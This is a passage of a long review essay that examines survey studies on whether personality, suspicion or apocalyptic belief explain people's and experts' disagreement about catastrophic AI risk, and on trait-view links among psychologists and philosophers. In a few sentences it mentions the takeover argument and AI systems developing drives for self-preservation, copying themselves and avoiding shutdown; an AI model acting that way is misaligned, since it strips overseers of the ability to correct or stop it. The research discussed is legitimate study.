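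Anxiety might also make people want precautions whatever they expect to happen. Jovančević and colleagues cite a study in which people high in neuroticism were more supportive of strict AI regulation, but so were agreeable people, who are warm and cooperative. In the study by Stein and colleagues, agreeable people liked AI more than others did (0.27), so people who want strict rules don't always dislike the technology.

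Concern about AI may also be too common by now to indicate an unusual temperament. In October 2025 the research group Clearer Thinking asked 403 people how concerned they were about 16 AI issues, from well-known ones to the possibility that AI suffers. It reports that 75% of the respondents had an average level of concern above "somewhat concerned". This doesn't prove that worry has grown since June 2023, because the questions were different.

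On this evidence, anxious members of the public may worry somewhat more about what AI will do to society, but none of these studies shows that they think catastrophe is more likely. If they did, they would not necessarily be mistaken, since anxious people may notice dangers that others miss. The relevant neuroticism scores for researchers come from the survey of people who work on AI alignment.

### The suspicious pessimist

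There is better evidence for suspicion than for anxiety as a source of negative attitudes to AI. In the regression by Stein and colleagues, conspiracy mentality predicted more negative attitudes (−0.22), and adding it raised the share of variation explained by four percentage points, to 14%. The researchers think that trust explains both this result and the one for agreeableness. Most people don't understand how AI works, so their opinion of it depends partly on their opinion of the companies and governments behind it. Coelho and colleagues cite a study that fits this explanation, in which people who trusted others more had more positive attitudes to AI and people who distrusted corporations had more negative ones.

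It would be easy to infer that suspicious people also expect AI to cause a catastrophe. A little arithmetic shows how weak that inference is. Conspiracy mentality has a correlation of −0.22 with liking AI, and in the American sample of 159, liking AI had a correlation of −0.30 with fear of the singularity. If suspicion affected this fear only by making people dislike AI, the correlation between suspicion and fear would be the product:

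−0.22 × −0.30 ≈ 0.07

That is tiny. But suspicion might also affect fear in other ways, and two correlations only set limits on the third:

0.07 ± √[(1 − 0.22²) × (1 − 0.30²)] ≈ 0.07 ± 0.93

The correlation between conspiracy mentality and fear of the singularity could therefore be anything from about −0.86 to almost 1. Values near either end are implausible, but the known correlations don't show whether people with a stronger conspiracy mentality fear the singularity more than others or less.

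Conspiracy mentality involves suspicion of powerful people, so it should make the misuse argument more convincing, especially the version in which a small group uses AI to rule everyone else. The argument that AI itself will take over doesn't involve a hidden group. A suspicious person might think that AI companies invented the danger of extinction to make their products sound impressive or to get regulations that suit them. That person would distrust the companies intensely but give a probability of takeover close to zero. None of the studies discussed here measured responses to the two arguments separately.

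### Expecting the end of the world

Matthew Billet and colleagues developed a questionnaire on beliefs about the end of the world for *End of world beliefs are common*, published in the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology. After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they surveyed 1,409 American adults from six groups: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people without a religion. The questionnaire measures five beliefs separately: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

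Nearly a third of the respondents thought the world would end within their lifetime. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction from AI is not obviously more apocalyptic than these respondents, although some of them meant a religious transformation rather than everyone's death.

Billet's team then randomly assigned each person to read about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological, which included unregulated AI. Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of its harm they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*).

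People who thought the end was near rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. Those who thought humans would cause the end also saw more risk. These links remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. This is evidence that apocalyptic belief is more than anxiety or suspicion, although popular accounts tend to treat all three as the same.

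The results are less informative about AI. Only about 280 people would have read about technological risk, and the published summaries combine all five kinds of risk. The study also measured severity, tolerance and support for action, and its only forecast is about the end of the world from any cause, not about an AI catastrophe.

A person's forecast of when the world will end may already reflect her opinion of AI. Someone who expects the end soon because she has read about AI and found the arguments convincing will score high on the nearness of the end, and if she is assigned technological risk, she will probably rate it as severe. The two answers will correlate because both express her opinion of AI, even though no separate apocalyptic disposition has influenced that opinion. The same could happen with someone who is worried about the climate and reads about environmental risk. To rule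 this out, researchers would need to know what each person thought would end the world, or to have measured the belief before AI was in the news.

### Unwarranted calm

Apocalyptic belief can also make people less alarmed. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that, in the same survey, people who thought a divine force would bring about the end were less willing to support measures to prevent a disaster. Someone who believes that God has fixed the date has little reason to support a safety regulation. People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk. Billet told the broadcaster DW that people who expect a utopia afterwards, and expect to help bring it about, can tolerate threats that distress others. People who saw the end as good also supported more extreme action, which the researchers could not explain.

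Some people have similar hopes for AI, believing that it will cure diseases and end poverty if humanity gets through a dangerous few years. Any resemblance to Billet's religious respondents is speculative, but such a hope could make a considerable risk seem acceptable to these people without changing their estimate of it.

The evidence on technological optimism is indirect. Brauner and colleagues measured technology readiness, the tendency to embrace new technologies and use them well. They also asked people how well they understood AI and could use it, which they call AI readiness. Averaging each person's ratings over the statements that he or she judged gave these correlations:

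| Trait | Expects the outcomes | Sees risk | Sees benefit | Overall view is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology readiness | Not significant | −0.15 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| AI readiness | 0.09 | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Openness to experience | 0.14 | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

People who readily take up technology liked the outcomes more and saw less risk in them, but were no more or less likely to expect them. People higher in openness expected more of the outcomes to happen but did not like them any more or less. One trait seems to affect attitudes and the other expectations, which fits the distinction between disliking AI and expecting a catastrophe. However, the expectation score combines good and bad outcomes, so it measures how much people think AI will do in general, not how much harm they think it will do.

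When the team considered both kinds of readiness together with age and gender, only AI readiness still predicted seeing less risk. Perhaps people who understand AI have found that many fears about it are groundless. But participants rated their own understanding, so some may be confident without understanding AI well.

A different mechanism could affect almost anyone who enjoys using AI. In the German survey, people who saw more benefit in AI saw much less risk (−0.64). Psychologists have found this pattern for many technologies, and Brauner and colleagues regard it as a cognitive bias in which people play down the risks of what they find useful and the benefits of what they find risky. The bias is especially misleading for AI, because the capability that would make AI systems useful is also what the takeover argument warns about. The benefits and risks should therefore rise together. Someone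 who has just watched AI do a week's work in an hour has reason to become more careful as well as more hopeful, but the bias may keep him from seeing the added risk.

Trust could mislead people, just as suspicion does when the companies are honest. Stein and colleagues suggest that agreeable people think well of others and so pay more attention to an invention's opportunities than to its risks. Whether they are right to be calm depends on whether the companies deserve this trust.

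Risk propensity is the most obvious trait that might make people calmer about AI risk, but the evidence on it is the weakest. Brauner and colleagues measured it with a single question, expecting people who like risk to see AI as an opportunity. They measured trust in other people too, but don't report how either trait correlated with views of AI, so their study isn't evidence for or against an effect. Even a clear result might not apply to extinction, because a man who enjoys motorcycle racing accepts a danger mainly to himself in return for a thrill, and may feel differently about risking his children's lives.

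Psychologists have studied alarm about AI much more than calm. Stein and colleagues list existing questionnaires, such as the AI Anxiety Scale and the Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale, and criticize several for asking only about negative impressions. People who have studied the arguments for catastrophe and rejected them will score low on such a scale, as will people who have never heard of them.

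## Traits and opinions measured among AI researchers

No published study appears to have compared AI researchers' scores on right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) or social dominance orientation (SDO) with which arguments about catastrophic risk convince them, so the claim that these dispositions divide the field is untested. The closest evidence is a survey that measured other traits in people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Other studies measured experts' knowledge and beliefs but not their personalities, and the results suggest other explanations for the disagreement.

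### The personalities of alignment researchers

In early 2024, AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, posted a survey on two web forums popular with alignment researchers and effective altruists. It promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Alignment researchers were eligible if they had a current grant, and effective altruists were eligible if they spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. About 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists took part, according to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

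Respondents completed questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and on three moral values, which AE Studio calls traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Other questions measured risk-taking, self-control, optimism, and how strongly they prefer a small sum of money now to a larger one later. AE Studio does not name a scale for RWA or SDO. Respondents then rated their agreement with statements about issues in their field, such as whether alignment research is on track and whether they support a pause in AI development.

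The alignment researchers scored higher than the general public on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap in neuroticism. Their agreeableness was about average. AE Studio suggests that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to the subject, which would fit the popular picture of the anxious pessimist.

The comparison is doubtful. Its "general public" appears to have been a sample from Brazil. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) also reports that most of the alignment researchers were under 30 and 84% were men. Age and sex both affect neuroticism scores, so a fair comparison needs people of the same age and sex.

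In a larger survey of effective altruists from 2018, about 1,500 people answered a short personality test. Men in their twenties and thirties scored nearly 0.4 standard deviations lower on neuroticism than other men their age, whereas AE Studio had found effective altruists more neurotic than the public. The two surveys used different questionnaires, and the movement's membership may have changed in the six years between them, but the 2018 comparison is more careful because it accounts for age and sex. It doesn't cover alignment researchers separately, so it is unclear whether they are more anxious than other people. If they are, their work could be the cause.

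On the remaining measures, alignment researchers seemed neither reckless nor gloomy. Fewer than 15% had a strong taste for risk, and most were very willing to wait for a larger sum of money. Some leaders of alignment organisations were extremely optimistic. Optimism here means a general temperament, measured with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is an optimist", so a leader could score high and still think that AI will probably kill everyone.

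Judging roughly from these scores, the alignment researchers are probably low in RWA as a group. In the dual-process model, RWA starts with low openness, and they were high in openness and low in traditionalism. Only four of them called themselves conservative, while about 55% were progressive to some extent. Their SDO is harder to guess. SDO starts with low agreeableness, on which they were average, although their high compassion scores suggest that few of them want some groups to dominate others.

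But a group's average on a trait does little to explain disagreement within the group. A trait can help explain that disagreement only if researchers with different opinions also differ on the trait.

### Predicting opinions from traits

AE Studio tried to predict alignment researchers' opinions from their trait scores with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Each tree splits people into groups with a series of questions, such as whether a person's liberty score is above 3, until most people in each group share an opinion. The method builds each tree from a random sample of respondents and bases each question on one of a few randomly chosen traits, so that the trees make different mistakes. To predict someone's opinion, the program runs their scores through every tree and picks the most common result.

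AE Studio reports that the predictions were "significantly above chance level" but gives no accuracy figure. The anonymised data and code are public, so others could calculate one.

The figure matters because beating chance can be easy. Each statement had five possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. With 125 people, a program that was right 27% of the time would do significantly better than chance but still be wrong about nearly three people in four. For the statement about a pause, it might even do worse than a simple rule. More than 60% of the researchers agreed with that statement, either somewhat or strongly, so always guessing the more common of those two answers would be right at least 30% of the time.

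The trait that helped most in predicting support for a pause was the liberty score. It's tempting to conclude that people who love liberty oppose a pause, or perhaps that they favour one. Neither conclusion follows, because of how such programs usually measure a trait's importance. They calculate how much less mixed the groups become after a tree divides people by that trait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers are evenly split on a pause. A common measure of how mixed they are is one minus the sum of the squared shares:

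before dividing: 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.50

Now suppose that the tree divides them into 50 people with high liberty scores, 60% of whom support a pause, and 50 with low scores, 40% of whom do. Each group then has the same value:

after dividing: 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48

The difference of 0.02 is attributed to the liberty score, and it would be the same size if the high scorers were the ones who opposed a pause.

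Importance doesn't measure the size of an effect either. Programs usually rescale importance scores to add up to 1, so a trait can rank first even when all the traits are nearly useless as predictors. For opinions on research into controlling AI, the top trait was the respondent's own self-control, which AE Studio finds intriguing. The connection may be real, but with so many traits and opinions, a few pairs will look meaningful by chance.

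The importance scores from the random forest also cannot show what causes what. In a comment on the results, Cameron Berg of AE Studio writes that liberty "generally mediates" researchers' willingness to support a pause. Mediation would mean that some other factor changes how much people value liberty, which in turn changes their view of a pause, but the random forest analysis did not test for this sequence. A researcher who fears that governments will use a pause to take control of computing might value liberty more as a result, and so might one who fears rule by machines, though the two would hold opposite views on a pause.

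The question was also broad, covering "pausing or dramatically slowing" AI development. Berg accepts that it can't separate people who want a full stop from those who want a slower pace, but says the aim was to learn whether researchers find the current pace acceptable. Support for either is an opinion about policy rather than an estimate of risk.

AE Studio reports one ordinary correlation between a trait and an opinion. Researchers who discounted future money more steeply were more in favour of theoretical alignment research (*r* = 0.19). AE Studio suggests that these people feel less urgency and so are more patient with work that won't produce results soon. Discounting accounts for less than 4% of the variation in support for this research, and a survey that tests many pairs of measures will produce a few correlations of that size by chance.

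### The dispute over who answered

Some readers of the results doubted that the respondents were typical alignment researchers. One had started the survey and given up. He found it long and its questions badly phrased, although the original invitation, AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers*, had promised a simple form that would take 10 to 15 minutes. He expected that busy, senior people would also have given up, or would never have started a survey from a little-known company, leaving a sample made up mostly of junior people on the edge of the field.

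AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment researchers had funding for their work, about 75% had been doing it for more than a year, and 18% helped to lead an organisation. Respondents came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and many smaller groups. This is a fair answer to the charge that they were hobbyists, but it is less convincing evidence of seniority. OpenAI would be listed even if only one respondent worked there, and someone who leads a two-person organisation counts as a leader.

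The donations may have influenced who took part. Respondents could choose the charity, and the most popular choice among alignment researchers was AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money at the time. One respondent said he had taken part largely to help it and wasn't sure he counted as an alignment researcher. Berg replied that only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp.

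The same respondent found in the public data that about 55% of researchers who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. Personality scores didn't seem to differ between the two groups. AE Studio says its main results hold when it leaves out various groups of respondents. Still, the liberty score is supposed to predict support for a pause, and the 20-point difference in that support is a reason to check whether the score also predicts it among published researchers alone.

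The effective altruists in AE Studio's survey rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk. In the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, David Moss of Rethink Priorities, which runs larger surveys of the same movement, said this finding was overstated. In his data, the most involved people, including more than 500 who worked for effective altruist organisations, ranked AI risk and pandemic prevention highest. Berg replied that AE Studio's respondents were highly involved too, and that the survey had asked how promising each cause was, whereas Moss had asked how much of the movement's resources each should get. But Berg also said he would give Moss's results more weight in deciding what to do. If AE Studio's effective altruists had unusual opinions, they may also have had unusual personalities, which weakens the finding that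 alignment researchers are less agreeable than effective altruists.

### Personality and choice of cause

The 2018 survey can also show whether personality affects how much priority people give to AI risk, at least among effective altruists. Its analysts calculated a single score for each person:

preference = average priority of long-term causes − average priority of near-term causes

The long-term causes were threats to humanity's existence, including AI risk, pandemics and nuclear war. The near-term causes were global poverty and mental health. After controlling for age and sex and correcting for the number of tests, the analysts found that people who try to see things from others' point of view were slightly less likely to prefer the long-term causes. All the associations with personality were small. None of the Big Five traits, including neuroticism, was a significant predictor after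 these checks.

A member of the movement who was studying data science analysed the same survey differently. For each of 11 causes, she compared the Big Five traits of people who thought it should be the top priority with those of people who thought it should get no resources. She had predicted that people who put AI safety first would be more open to experience, but the data did not support this. Ten of her 55 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

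The 55 comparisons reused many of the same people, so one unusual group could have produced several of the ten significant results. None of the ten passes a strict correction for 55 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.0009. The lowest was 0.009, for the finding that people who put climate change first were more conscientious than those who would spend nothing on it. That difference might reflect sex rather than personality, because women in the survey were more likely than men to favour work on climate change, and women tend to score higher on conscientiousness. The comparisons also left out everyone with moderate opinions, who were the great majority.

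Nearly everyone in these surveys had already joined a movement that takes AI risk seriously. If personality determines who joins, a survey of members will miss most of its effect. Researchers would need to compare members with people who heard the same arguments but did not join to see that effect.

### What experts know about the arguments

AI experts might disagree about catastrophic risk because some have never encountered the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this by surveying 111 people, most of them academics. They were recruited mainly from researchers who had published at a leading AI conference, and about 10% of those invited replied. Respondents rated how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, but the survey included no personality scales.

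People who thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. In the contrasting view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

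| Statement | Share of experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| We can always just turn off badly behaved AIs | 35% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

Field concludes that experts hold one of two distinct worldviews, but the clusters are groups of statements, and people may not divide as neatly. If 43% think the risks are overstated and 77% think researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must think both. Holding both views is sensible, because a person can believe that the warnings go too far and still want someone to work on the problem.

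The experts' knowledge of the arguments was uneven. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the central step of the takeover argument, that power and survival help with almost any goal. Experts who knew it better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated (*r* = −0.23). Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts familiar with this term, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

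Field infers that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. That is a plausible explanation, and it needs no psychological trait. But a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation, and a handful of people could have produced much of it. About 8% of the respondents seem to have been AI safety researchers, who were far less likely than the others to call the risks overstated, by about 1.45 standard deviations. Suppose, with an invented number, that they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence. Even if familiarity made no difference within either group, the correlation across everyone would be:

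0.08 × 0.92 × 1.5 × (−1.45) ≈ −0.16

Most of the correlation might therefore arise only because people who work on AI safety know its vocabulary and worry about AI risk. The correlation among the academics alone would be more informative.

It is also unclear whether unfamiliarity with the arguments causes scepticism or scepticism causes unfamiliarity, since people who find the first argument they hear ridiculous are unlikely to read a second. Half of the experts expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, although most of them didn't know the technical term for the idea, so people can apparently reach a premise of the takeover argument without having read about it.

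*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports that 75 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, surveyed in August 2020, disagreed considerably about which scenarios for an existential catastrophe were most likely. They were surely familiar with the arguments about AI risk, so something other than unfamiliarity must divide them, whether temperament, judgement or training.

### What reading and conversation change

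If unfamiliarity with the arguments causes scepticism, reading them should reduce it. Field tested this by randomly assigning each expert one of four short readings, then asking about the nine statements again. The first, by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, summarised the case for worrying about alignment. The second, by the technologist Bill Joy, was an older warning mostly about other technologies. The third, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, was a dramatic scenario of the near future. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI that didn't mention extinction.

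Participants' opinions shifted slightly towards more concern, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing. Some of their objections to the readings were about what counts as evidence. One participant wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another complained that anyone with a scientific mind knows better than to extend a line on a graph.

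Field takes the lack of movement as evidence that experts have robust worldviews, and suggests that people may be defensive. A simpler possibility is that five minutes isn't long enough to change someone's mind. Only 87 experts reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. Researchers who change their minds about AI risk often say it took months, many conversations and a good deal of their own thinking.

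In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking for their reactions. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes an attempt to use this and other data to test whether demographic information could predict which conversations would still have an effect months later. The attempt did not consider personality, and the analysis was so messy that Gates gave up on publishing the details.

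According to Field, Gates also found that machine-learning researchers prefer texts written for people like them, usually by other machine-learning researchers, with more technical content and less philosophy. This may reflect trust in colleagues as much as a taste for technical detail, since colleagues usually write the more technical texts. The readings by Russell and the others also suggest that liking a text is different from being persuaded by it. Researchers could separate the effects of author and content by giving all participants the same text and varying only the name and profession on the first page.

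*Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* found in AI Impacts data that researchers with five years of experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research. This may reflect a disposition, such as greater openness to new ideas among young people. But newer researchers also have less invested in existing methods, and they entered the field when people were already discussing its dangers.

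### Eight weeks of debate

In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to try to persuade each other over eight weeks in the spring of 2023. The worried participants were specialists in AI or existential risk. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. The two groups discussed the arguments and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

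During the study, the worried participants' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried participants' final estimate was still more than 150 times as high as the sceptics'.

The participants' expectations for the next few years explained little of this gap. One of the most informative questions they found was whether independent evaluators would discover before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer to the best question would, on average, narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by only about one point. It found no sign that the groups had misunderstood each other or made too little effort, and concluded that much of the gap came from different worldviews. The sceptics started by assuming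 that the world usually changes slowly, which made extinction within a century seem unlikely. The worried group's starting point was that more capable species have driven less capable ones to extinction, much as in the second species argument.

The sceptics and the worried participants were closer on a longer timescale. Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a collapse in population or human well-being within the next thousand years, the median sceptic said 30% and the median worried participant said 40%. So the sceptics could imagine AI ending badly, but they expected it to take much longer and perhaps to stop short of killing everyone.

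The study's 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, and the two groups differed in profession as well as opinion, so the study supports few conclusions about AI researchers in general. But its results make it hard to believe that explaining the arguments well would be enough to produce agreement.

### Whether a worldview is a disposition

Field and the Forecasting Research Institute both use "worldview" for whatever remains when facts and arguments fail to settle a disagreement. The term could refer to a disposition, such as a general distrust of dramatic claims, or to prior beliefs, meaning what a person thought before seeing the latest evidence. Neither study measured a disposition, and prior beliefs can explain most of the findings.

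Suppose that a new discovery is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as it is if AI isn't. Two people who both accept this should multiply their odds of catastrophe by ten. Starting from the institute's final medians, they would reach:

sceptic: 0.12% → odds of 0.0012 × 10 = 0.012 → about 1.2%

worried: 20% → odds of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 → about 71%

Both have responded to the evidence in exactly the same way, but they are now 70 percentage points apart instead of 20. Their disagreement comes from their different starting estimates, and neither has shown an unusual temperament, though an observer might call the sceptic stubborn and the other person an alarmist.

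Field's clusters can also be explained without differences in disposition, because the beliefs in them support one another. If an AI system has no goals of its own, it has no reason to resist being turned off, and a machine that people can always turn off is unlikely to wipe them out. Accepting the first belief gives a person good reason to accept the other two, so the three would correlate even among people with identical personalities.

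A disposition might still explain researchers' starting points. Field draws on AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between two ways of thinking about AI safety. People who take the engineering approach start with the failures of existing systems and ask which will get worse. Those who take the philosophy approach consider what very advanced systems would be like in the limit, and accept thought experiments that no current system could act out. Someone who prefers the engineering approach may dismiss the takeover argument because it is abstract, before considering whether any particular step is wrong.

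A general distrust of abstract argument would count as a disposition if it were stable and affected a person's judgement of many subjects. It could also be a habit people learn at work. An engineer who has watched a dozen elegant predictions fail has reason to distrust the next one, but the same person might have become less cautious working in a philosophy department. The 2018 survey included a closely related measure, need for cognition, with statements such as "The notion of thinking abstractly is appealing to me". Effective altruists scored very high, averaging 4.35 out of 5, which suggests that a taste for abstraction may help determine who takes AI risk seriously. However, sceptical AI researchers also solve abstract problems for a living, and it isn't clear whether they would score any lower.

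The two interpretations predict different answers to questions unrelated to AI. If the sceptics distrust long chains of reasoning in general, they should also give a lower probability than the worried group to, for example, a nuclear war causing crop failures and then the collapse of civilisation. If the two groups differ only in their beliefs about machines, they should give that scenario about the same probability. A belief that the world changes slowly falls between the two interpretations, since it applies to many subjects but historical evidence could overturn it.

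## Traits and disputed views in other expert fields

Surveys of AI researchers have not shown whether psychological traits are linked to disagreement in the field, because they were too small or measured the wrong things. Larger surveys of psychologists, philosophers and toxicologists have tested whether traits predict experts' views on open questions in their own fields. Some traits do, but weakly, and an expert's specialty, methods or employer often predicts those views at least as well.

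### Sixteen disputes in psychology

Sulik, Rim and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these surveys, reported in *Differences in psychologists' cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides*. They emailed 278,692 addresses of people who had published in psychology journals, and 7,973 people completed the survey, a response rate of 3%. Respondents gave their position on 16 disputed themes by moving a slider between two opposing statements. One theme was whether people behave as rational, self-interested agents. Another was whether the things psychologists study, such as short-term memory, really exist or are only theoretical constructs. On every theme, some respondents chose each extreme.

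The team also measured cognitive traits, such as enjoyment of hard thinking, a need for order and the vividness of mental images. The survey had no scale for right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) or social dominance orientation (SDO). It included a short "dominance" scale, with items such as "I find it easy to manipulate others", but that scale measures personal influence, not SDO.

Tolerance of ambiguity, a liking for problems without clear cues or a certain solution, was linked to more of the themes than any other trait. Psychologists who scored high on it were less likely to see people as rationally self-interested (−0.181), to think that constructs such as working memory are real (−0.154), or to find computers a useful analogy for the mind (−0.132). They were more likely to prefer explanations that consider several mental processes together (0.122) and to stress people's social environment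 (0.080).

These links are small, and no trait had a correlation stronger than 0.18 with any theme. Answers about rational self-interest had a standard deviation of 24.3 points on the 100-point slider, so an extra standard deviation of tolerance goes with a shift of about 4 points in those answers.

### Comparing traits with methods

The coefficients for research areas and methods look much larger than those for traits. Evolutionary psychologists, for instance, scored 1.293 standard deviations higher than other respondents on whether psychology should pay more attention to evolution. But this coefficient compares people inside a group with everyone outside it, whereas a trait coefficient gives the expected difference for one extra standard deviation of the trait. Comparing −0.181 directly with 1.293 therefore exaggerates how much more the research area matters.

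Converting the coefficients to correlations makes them comparable. Of the 7,973 respondents, 3,927 (49%) ran behavioural experiments on typical adults, and they rated the social environment as less important than other respondents did, with a coefficient of −0.413. Multiplying by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer gives:

*r* = −0.413 × √(0.49 × 0.51) ≈ −0.21

The coefficient for tolerance of ambiguity on the same theme, 0.080, is already a correlation. The method's coefficient looks five times as large, but its correlation is only about two and a half times as large. The published test statistics allow the same conversion for other areas and methods:

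| Predictor | Disputed theme | Reported coefficient | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in evolutionary psychology | Evolution matters | 1.293 | 0.31 |
| Works in cognitive neuroscience | Neurobiology is essential | 0.753 | 0.28 |
| Runs experiments on typical adults | Social environment matters | −0.413 | −0.21 |
| Uses neuroimaging | Social environment matters | −0.515 | −0.17 |
| Tolerance of ambiguity | People are rationally self-interested | −0.181 | −0.18 |
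| Tolerance of ambiguity | Social environment matters | 0.080 | 0.08 |

The strongest link between a trait and a view is therefore about as strong as the link between using brain scanners and playing down the social environment. The strongest links overall are still with research areas, but some of these are unsurprising, since few people would become evolutionary psychologists if they thought evolution didn't matter.

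### What survives the controls

A trait might predict a psychologist's views only because it led her into a particular specialism, where she learned them. To check this, Sulik and colleagues calculated how similar each pair of respondents was in views, traits, research areas, methods and topics. People with similar traits tended to have similar views even after controlling for how similar their research was. The estimate for traits was 0.022, compared with 0.046 for methods, 0.026 for areas and 0.008 for topics.

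All four numbers are tiny, partly because the calculation averages over every trait and theme, including pairs with no connection. A single theme is easier to interpret. Tolerance of ambiguity had a correlation of −0.10 with the belief that neurobiology is the key to human behaviour. The estimate was almost unchanged (−0.105) after the team adjusted for factors including whether people worked in cognitive neuroscience or used neuroimaging, so the link doesn't come merely from brain scientists being intolerant of ambiguity.

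Controls of this kind can also remove too much. Suppose that a dislike of ambiguity leads some people to choose neuroscience, and they then absorb its assumptions. The trait would indirectly influence their views, but controlling for research area would hide that influence. But years in a laboratory might also change how much ambiguity a person tolerates.

The team also matched consenting respondents' answers to their publication records. Psychologists with similar traits tended to publish with similar co-authors, write similar abstracts and cite similar work, even when the analysis controlled for what they studied and how. But for citations, the estimate for research area (0.299) was about a hundred times the estimate for traits (0.003). The analysis included more than 11 million pairs of people, so even a trivial link would be statistically significant. The results are evidence that traits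 are reflected in published work, but not that they influence it much.

Sulik and colleagues mention a 2018 attempt by Winking to explain disagreements over the value of different research methods for controversial topics in psychology. Researchers' politics mostly did not explain them. Political ideology might seem a better explanation for expert disputes than tolerance of ambiguity, particularly because right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) and social dominance orientation (SDO) both overlap with it, but Winking's result is some evidence against assuming that any expert dispute with political implications must have a political cause.

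### Philosophers and their temperaments

William James claimed in 1907 that temperament biases philosophers more strongly than any of their objective premises. In *The psychology of philosophy* (2021), Yaden and Anderson tested the general idea by asking 314 professional philosophers 30 standard philosophical questions, such as whether God exists and whether people have free will, along with questions about their personality, well-being and experiences. They found "limited to no support" for personality as a predictor of philosophical views.

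In tests of preregistered hypotheses, agreeable philosophers were slightly more likely to believe in God (0.12), and conscientious philosophers were slightly more likely to think that a being physically identical to a human could lack consciousness (0.13). Neither trait predicted the broader group of anti-naturalist views to which these beliefs belong. In the exploratory analysis, no link with any Big Five trait remained statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

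Other characteristics predicted philosophical views better. Philosophers who liked numerical information were more likely to be consequentialists, who judge acts by their results (0.22), and to think that the mind is physical (0.20). Those who denied free will were less satisfied with their lives (−0.24) and had more symptoms of anxiety and depression (0.21). Right-leaning philosophers were more likely to believe in God (0.32) and in a kind of free will that is incompatible with determinism (0.30), so politics predicted views here, although it mostly had not in Winking's research. By far the strongest link was between having had a profound religious experience and believing in God (0.63), but Yaden and Anderson note that the two measures partly overlap.

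Despite the null result for personality, small effects like those found in psychology could easily exist among philosophers. With 314 people and a correction for testing 70 views, a correlation had to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant. The largest correlation for a trait among the psychologists, 0.18, would have missed that threshold, and a true correlation of 0.10 would have had about a 5% chance of reaching it. The personality test also had only two items per trait.

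In a comment on Daily Nous' *What Predicts Professional Philosophers’ Views?*, Gene Witmer points out that views might produce traits, rather than the reverse. Concluding that free will doesn't exist may make someone less happy, and someone who believes that God has a plan may find it easier to be patient with an annoying colleague.

Byrd (2022), in *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, studied how people reason rather than their temperament. His reflection tests use questions with an appealing wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The larger of his two studies had 705 participants, of whom about 280 had a philosophy PhD or were studying for one. People who got more of the questions right were less likely to believe in God (−0.35) and more likely to think that the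 mind is physical (0.29). They were also more willing to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five (0.19).

Most of these links disappeared when Byrd controlled for philosophical training, personality, numeracy and other factors. Of the eight views he tested this way, reflection still predicted those about God, the meaning of names and whether science describes reality. Its estimated link with answers to the trolley question fell to about zero. Philosophical training clearly predicted several views, including those about names and personal identity.

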